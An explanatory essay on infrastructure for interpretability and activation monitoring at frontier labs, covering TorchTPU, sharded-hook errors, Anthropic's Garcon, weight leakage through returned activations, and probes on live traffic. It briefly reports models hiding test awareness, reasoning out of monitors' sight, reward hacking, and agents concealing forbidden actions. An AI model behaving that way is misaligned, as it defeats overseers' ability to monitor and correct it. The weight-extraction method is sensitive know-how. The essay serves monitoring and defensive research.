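*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Google trains and serves Gemini, its main model family, on its own TPUs. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that Google uses JAX heavily and has historically tuned TPUs around it. This is consistent with published work by DeepMind's interpretability team, which had JAX in mind when it described its greenlets and source patches.

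Anthropic serves Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs, according to its postmortem on the TPU precision bug. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company has signed TPU and GPU contracts worth about $800 billion. Of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third went to serving customers. The postmortem also shows that Claude runs on TPUs through XLA. This doesn't establish which framework Anthropic uses, because both JAX and PyTorch can send programs to XLA.

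OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it was making PyTorch its standard framework. The announcement is nearly seven years old, so it is weak evidence about the software behind the company's current models. The evidence that Meta uses PyTorch is stronger, since the company created it and still employs a team that develops it.

The laboratories have not disclosed how they divide their largest models across chips, which intervention tools their researchers use on those models today, or how much live traffic their monitors read. Anthropic has not said which framework it uses on each kind of chip. The fullest public description of a laboratory's internal intervention tool, Anthropic's account of Garcon, dates from 2021.

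### PyTorch on Google's and Amazon's chips

Until recently, a laboratory that chose TPUs had a strong reason to choose JAX as well. PyTorch has run on TPUs since 2020 through the PyTorch/XLA package, but according to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), the package compiled slowly, had no proper eager mode, and made developers mark in their source code which regions to compile.

Google began work on TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released the code on 20 October 2026. According to PyTorch's documentation, it will replace PyTorch/XLA. A developer moves a model to a TPU with `model.to("tpu")`, and Google has checked that the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models run without further changes. TorchTPU also supports `torch.compile`, using Dynamo to capture the graph and XLA to compile it.

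Eager execution matters more for hooks, and Basile and colleagues describe three versions of it. Debug Eager runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish. Strict Eager also launches one operation at a time but doesn't wait for it to finish, like ordinary PyTorch on a GPU. Fused Eager collects operations as Python issues them and combines them into larger pieces, which makes it between 50 and more than 100 per cent faster than Strict Eager.

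In all three modes, Python still runs the model's code on every call, so an ordinary hook should run every time. In Fused Eager, a hook that inspects values probably reduces the speedup. The toy model's five operations could form one piece, but a hook that prints h needs the result of the first three, so the piece has to end there.

Amazon also opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, which connects PyTorch to its Trainium chips, as Google released TorchTPU, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). On TPUs, the inference engine vLLM accepts models written in either PyTorch or JAX and sends both through the same path to the compiler.

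TorchTPU does not change how Google has written Gemini, and a researcher with a model in JAX would still need a PyTorch version of it to use TorchTPU. But a laboratory's choice of chip no longer determines its framework, which weakens any argument that TPUs by themselves require a new kind of intervention tool.

### A norm computed on half an activation

Sharding, which divides a model's arrays between devices, affects interventions in both frameworks. In tensor parallelism, a common form of sharding, each device holds part of every layer's weight matrices. Suppose an MLP has four neurons with activations h = [1, 2, 2, 4], and each neuron writes to the residual stream with a weight of 1. The MLP adds 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 to the stream.

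With two devices, A computes the first two neurons and B the other two. Each device adds up its own neurons' contributions, and the devices then exchange these partial sums so that both have the total. A PyTorch hook runs separately on each device, and what it receives depends on the site:

| Site | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations h | [1, 2] | [2, 4] |
| MLP output before the exchange | 3 | 6 |
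| MLP output after the exchange | 9 | 9 |
| Residual stream | full copy | full copy |

Now suppose a researcher wants to rescale h so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 10. The norm is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5, so the right answer is to double every entry. The MLP would then add 18. The obvious hook is

```
def rescale(module, args, output):
    return output * 10 / output.norm()
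```

but each device computes the norm of its own slice:

```
A: norm √5  = 2.24,   new slice [4.47, 8.94]
B: norm √20 = 4.47,   new slice [4.47, 8.94]
```

The MLP adds 26.8 instead of 18, and PyTorch raises no error because every array has the expected shape. Patching h with itself wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since each device would save its own slice and write it back correctly. The researcher would have to compare the result with an unsharded model's.

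The correct hook adds up the squares across devices before it takes the root:

```
def rescale(module, args, output):
    total = (output ** 2).sum()              # 5 on A, 20 on B
    torch.distributed.all_reduce(total)      # 25 on both
    return output * 10 / total.sqrt()
```

In JAX, the programmer normally writes code for the whole array, and the compiler works out what each device has to do:

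```
mesh = jax.make_mesh((2,), ("model",))
split = NamedSharding(mesh, P("model"))
h = jax.device_put(jnp.array([1., 2., 2., 4.]), split)

@jax.jit
def rescale(h):
    return h * 10 / jnp.linalg.norm(h)

rescale(h)      # [2, 4, 4, 8]
```

The two halves of `h` are on different devices, but `norm` means the norm of all four numbers, so the compiler inserts the exchange between devices. This is probably JAX's best practical advantage for interventions on very large models. The exception is `jax.shard_map`, which programmers use to control each device's work themselves. Code inside it receives only one device's slice, so the researcher can make the same mistake as in PyTorch.

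PyTorch has an equivalent of the whole-array view. Its DTensor records how PyTorch has divided the tensor, so `norm()` on a DTensor gives 5, the norm of the whole array. But by default, PyTorch's standard helper for tensor parallelism converts a split layer's output back into an ordinary tensor with only the local slice, so a hook may not receive a DTensor.

Steering and conditional hooks can go wrong in similar ways. A hook that adds 4 to the MLP output before the exchange runs on both devices, so the total rises by 8. If a hook changes the residual stream on only one device, the two copies differ from then on, which is why vLLM-Lens steers every copy. A hook that ablates h when its norm exceeds 4 should ablate all four neurons, but only B's slice has a norm above 4, so A's neurons still add 3. If the code that runs when the condition is met also exchanges data between devices, B can wait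 forever for a message that A never sends.

### Different programs on different devices

*TorchTPU* (2026), a slide deck that Google presented at a PyTorch event in Paris, contrasts how PyTorch and JAX organise processes. PyTorch runs one per device, and these processes may run different code. JAX runs one per host, a machine with several chips, and is designed for every process to run the same program.

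Researchers often want one process to do something the others don't. For example, a hook that saves the residual stream might write to disk only from the first device, because the other copies are identical. Basile and colleagues give a similar example, in which the first process does a little extra logging. PyTorch/XLA couldn't handle such differences, so developers had to remove them. TorchTPU accepts them and separates out the communication steps where necessary, but XLA still optimises best when all devices run the same code. Researchers working at this scale therefore benefit from writing interventions the way JAX requires, even in PyTorch.

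### Garcon

Anthropic encountered the problem of sharded models early. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *Garcon* that researchers studied small models in notebooks with PyTorch hooks, but had no obvious way to do this once a model needed more than one machine. The team moved the model to a server and used the notebook as a client.

To start an experiment, the researcher gave Garcon a name and the location of a saved model, and Garcon calculated how many GPUs to use. The researcher could attach a Python function to any of the model's named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The function received the activation and could return a replacement, as a PyTorch hook does. The server ran one process per GPU. The first process received each request, passed it to the others, carried it out with them, and collected the results.

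The functions ran on the server, so they could reduce the data before sending anything back. For example, Elhage and colleagues describe a search for the text that most activates each neuron. The function keeps a list of the ten highest activations per neuron and updates it as the model processes up to millions of examples. Returning the full activations for every example would have made the search orders of magnitude slower.

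By the end of 2021, Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all of its interpretability work, including on models small enough to run in a notebook, because a server could keep a popular model loaded. Garcon added about 1,000 lines of code to the company's existing infrastructure. Several people could share a server because it kept each connection's saved data separate. The nnsight team, however, later reported that each Garcon user needed a separate copy of the model.

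Garcon supports both sides of the argument. Large models did require new infrastructure, and a team outside Anthropic could not have used it because it depended on the company's own model code. But moving from one GPU to many machines didn't by itself require a new way of writing interventions, since a probe function follows the same convention as a PyTorch hook. However, Garcon's developers put flexibility ahead of speed and built it for research, well before monitoring live traffic became a priority.

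### Running a researcher's code next to the weights

Garcon sent arbitrary Python code to the server. This is convenient among trusted colleagues, but a probe function could in principle read files, open a network connection or copy the model's parameters. Garcon also had a command for downloading parameters. A company worried that an employee, or an outsider with a stolen password, could steal its model's parameters may not want to run such code on its most capable model.

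A server can accept only a description of the intervention, made of approved operations, as early nnsight did for the public service NDIF. It can also use the buffer design from inference engines, in which the researcher supplies only numbers for a formula such as h ← keep × h + delta. Neither design runs the researcher's code on the server, so users can't open files or network connections there.

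They can still leak weights through the activations they return. In the toy model, suppose a researcher can read 2x + 1 at two inputs:

```
x = 0 gives 1
x = 2 gives 5
slope = (5 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 2,   intercept = 1
```

The slope and intercept are the neuron's weights. The same method works on a full matrix. If a layer computes Wx from a vector x with d entries, then d independent input vectors, placed side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their outputs Y, give

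Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

apart from rounding error. For d = 8,192, one long prompt could supply enough tokens. A secure service therefore has to limit how much data leaves it, whatever form the interventions take. If it returns one number per prompt, such as a logit difference, a user would need about 67 million prompts to collect as many numbers as there are in a single 8,192 × 8,192 matrix.

The security argument for a restricted interface is strongest for outside researchers and for staff who don't otherwise have access to the weights. For an internal team that already works on the model's code, such an interface reduces risk only slightly while considerably limiting what the team can do. The team could instead run ordinary hooks on isolated machines that limit and log outgoing data.

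### Monitors on live traffic

Monitoring has become the most pressing reason to build interventions into production systems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete understanding of networks to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text may therefore miss more than it used to.

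According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation from the residual stream into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

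Google has deployed simpler monitors, in the form of probes, in user-facing versions of Gemini. These were informed by findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studied probes that detect attempts to use the model for cyberattacks. In that study, probes that worked on short texts often failed on long ones. Averaging scores across tokens can cause this. If one suspicious token scores 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.1 over 10 tokens but 0.0001 over 10,000. Taking the maximum keeps the score at 1, but it also gives every harmless token a chance to raise a false alarm.

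OpenAI's monitoring also includes classifiers that read activations, according to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough?* Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, is developing probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on the task. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time.

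Monitoring and patching experiments require different things from a tool. A monitor's site is fixed, and it usually reads activations without changing them. But it has to work on every request, including those an engine processes in several chunks, so a probe that takes a maximum must carry the highest score so far from one chunk to the next. On a fleet like Anthropic's, the monitor also has to work on three kinds of chip, which round differently, so a threshold chosen on one kind needs checking on the others.

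The amount of computation that monitoring requires depends mainly on the type of monitor. Producing one token takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations in a model with 70 billion parameters, and a linear probe on a vector of 8,192 numbers takes about 16,000. The probe's arithmetic is negligible, so its overhead depends on whether it interrupts the compiled program. A written description of an activation takes far more computation, because the model that writes it is as large as the original. If a description is 100 tokens long, describing one activation for every 1,000 generated tokens adds roughly 10 per cent to the computation for generation, while describing one for every token would multiply it by about 100. A laboratory would probably use a linear probe to choose which activations to describe.

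Ordinary hooks are a poor fit for this work, which needs something like DMI-Lib's buffers and background threads. The activation takes only 16 KB, so once it has left the engine, the describing model can run elsewhere.

### Model code that other teams own

An interpretability team also depends on colleagues with different priorities. In the DeepMind team's 2024 update, Kramár calls interpretability one of the more intrusive uses of a codebase. AST patching does not modify the codebase owners' files, but a patch can break when the owners next change them.

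The alternative is for the model's owners to maintain a short list of named sites, as they would any other interface. A name like `layers.4.mlp.post_activation` could then refer to the same value in the training code and in the serving engine, on any chip. The owners would have to test these sites whenever they changed the model, so that the interpretability and monitoring teams would no longer discover broken sites only after the change. This work is easier to justify for monitoring than it was for research alone, because an unannounced change to the residual stream could now disable a safety system.

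### Reasons to keep the existing designs

None of this necessarily requires a design specific to JAX. The DeepMind team published the most detailed account of interventions in JAX, and Kramár says that its solutions, apart from the one for layer stacking, don't rely on JAX and may suit PyTorch equally well. The greenlet loop and the source patches are Python techniques. Layer stacking is the exception because it deals with `scan`, but it needs only a few extra lines in the loop.

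PyTorch users face the same constraints once they leave eager mode. A vLLM server with CUDA graphs needs intervention sites chosen in advance, whether its model comes from a frontier laboratory or Hugging Face. Open tools already work under these constraints, and vLLM-Lens has run probes on a trillion-parameter model. A laboratory could adapt the same methods to its own engine without inventing a new kind of intervention.

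Another argument is that much interpretability research uses small models, for which hooks are fast enough. DeepMind's 2024 update studied GPT-2 XL and models of similar size, but it warns that some of the field's more ambitious goals, such as finding safety-relevant features, are probably out of reach on models that small. The LessWrong post on monitoring reports that some probes performed worse on larger models and harder tasks. Small models are still the best place to develop a method, but a laboratory that wants to understand its own model eventually has to study it.

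The laboratories' priorities have also moved towards problems that arise in large models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. At Anthropic, Lindsey lists investigations of real incidents, including attacks by AI agents on outside systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, so they are hard to do on a substitute model. They also involve a lot of data. For a 200,000-token record of an agent's work, saving a residual stream of 8,192 numbers per token takes 3.3 GB per layer, or 262 GB for 80 layers. Investigators can't know in advance which sites will matter, so they need something closer to Garcon than to a monitor with one fixed site.

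Coding agents may reduce the need for a polished design. If an agent can read an unfamiliar codebase, add buffers at the right places and write the tests in an hour, a laboratory has less reason to build a general library. IRTK, the JAX library that Anthropic's Opus model initially wrote, suggests that agents can at least produce such tools, though its existence is little evidence of their quality. Agents save more effort in writing instrumentation than in establishing that it can be trusted. Tests matter more when code is easier to write, because a sharded norm that comes out at 2.24 instead of 5 looks just as plausible when an agent wrote the code.

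Agents are also starting to use these tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents access to written descriptions of activations and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than the baselines. An awkward interface hinders an agent less than a person, but an agent can run far more experiments, so speed matters more. Letting an agent run arbitrary code alongside the weights also makes the security problem worse.

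There is a strong case for new infrastructure at frontier laboratories, but a weak one for a new way of describing interventions. A laboratory needs a server that hides sharding from researchers during exploration, and a serving engine with planned outputs for monitors. Both can use ideas that already exist in PyTorch and JAX. They should share site names and tests so that a finding made on the server can become a monitor in the serving engine without anyone having to identify the site again.

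### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of the interventions a laboratory's researchers run. A server like Garcon could log the site and operation of each one for six months. If nearly all of them used a few sites and could be written as h ← keep × h + delta, the laboratory could build those sites and that operation into its compiled model and retire most other tools. If a third needed a new site or arbitrary Python, removing hooks would slow the research. The OrigaMI survey of published methods is a start, but it mostly covered methods that suit deployed models.

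TorchTPU now allows a fairer comparison of the frameworks. A team could run the same sharded model on the same TPUs in PyTorch and in JAX, have researchers write the same interventions in each, and check every result against an unsharded copy of the model. The comparison should count wrong results as well as hours of work, because JAX's whole-array view is most useful if it prevents errors that researchers wouldn't otherwise notice.

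An activation monitor should be judged by whether it catches bad behaviour that a text monitor misses, at the same cost and rate of false alarms. The LessWrong post likewise distinguishes finding useful information inside a model from improving on simpler behavioural methods. If the advantage is small, laboratories have less reason to change their serving engines, but if it grows as models write down less of their reasoning, planned outputs for activations will be worth maintaining even if hardly any researchers use them for experiments.

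The argument about coding agents depends on how well they can maintain source patches as the model changes. A laboratory could let agents repair the patches after each change for several months, then count the hours people spent reviewing the repairs and the errors that got past the tests. It could make the same counts for sites that the model's owners maintain by hand. If the agents' patches proved as reliable and took less of people's time, there would be little reason to ask the owners to maintain the sites.
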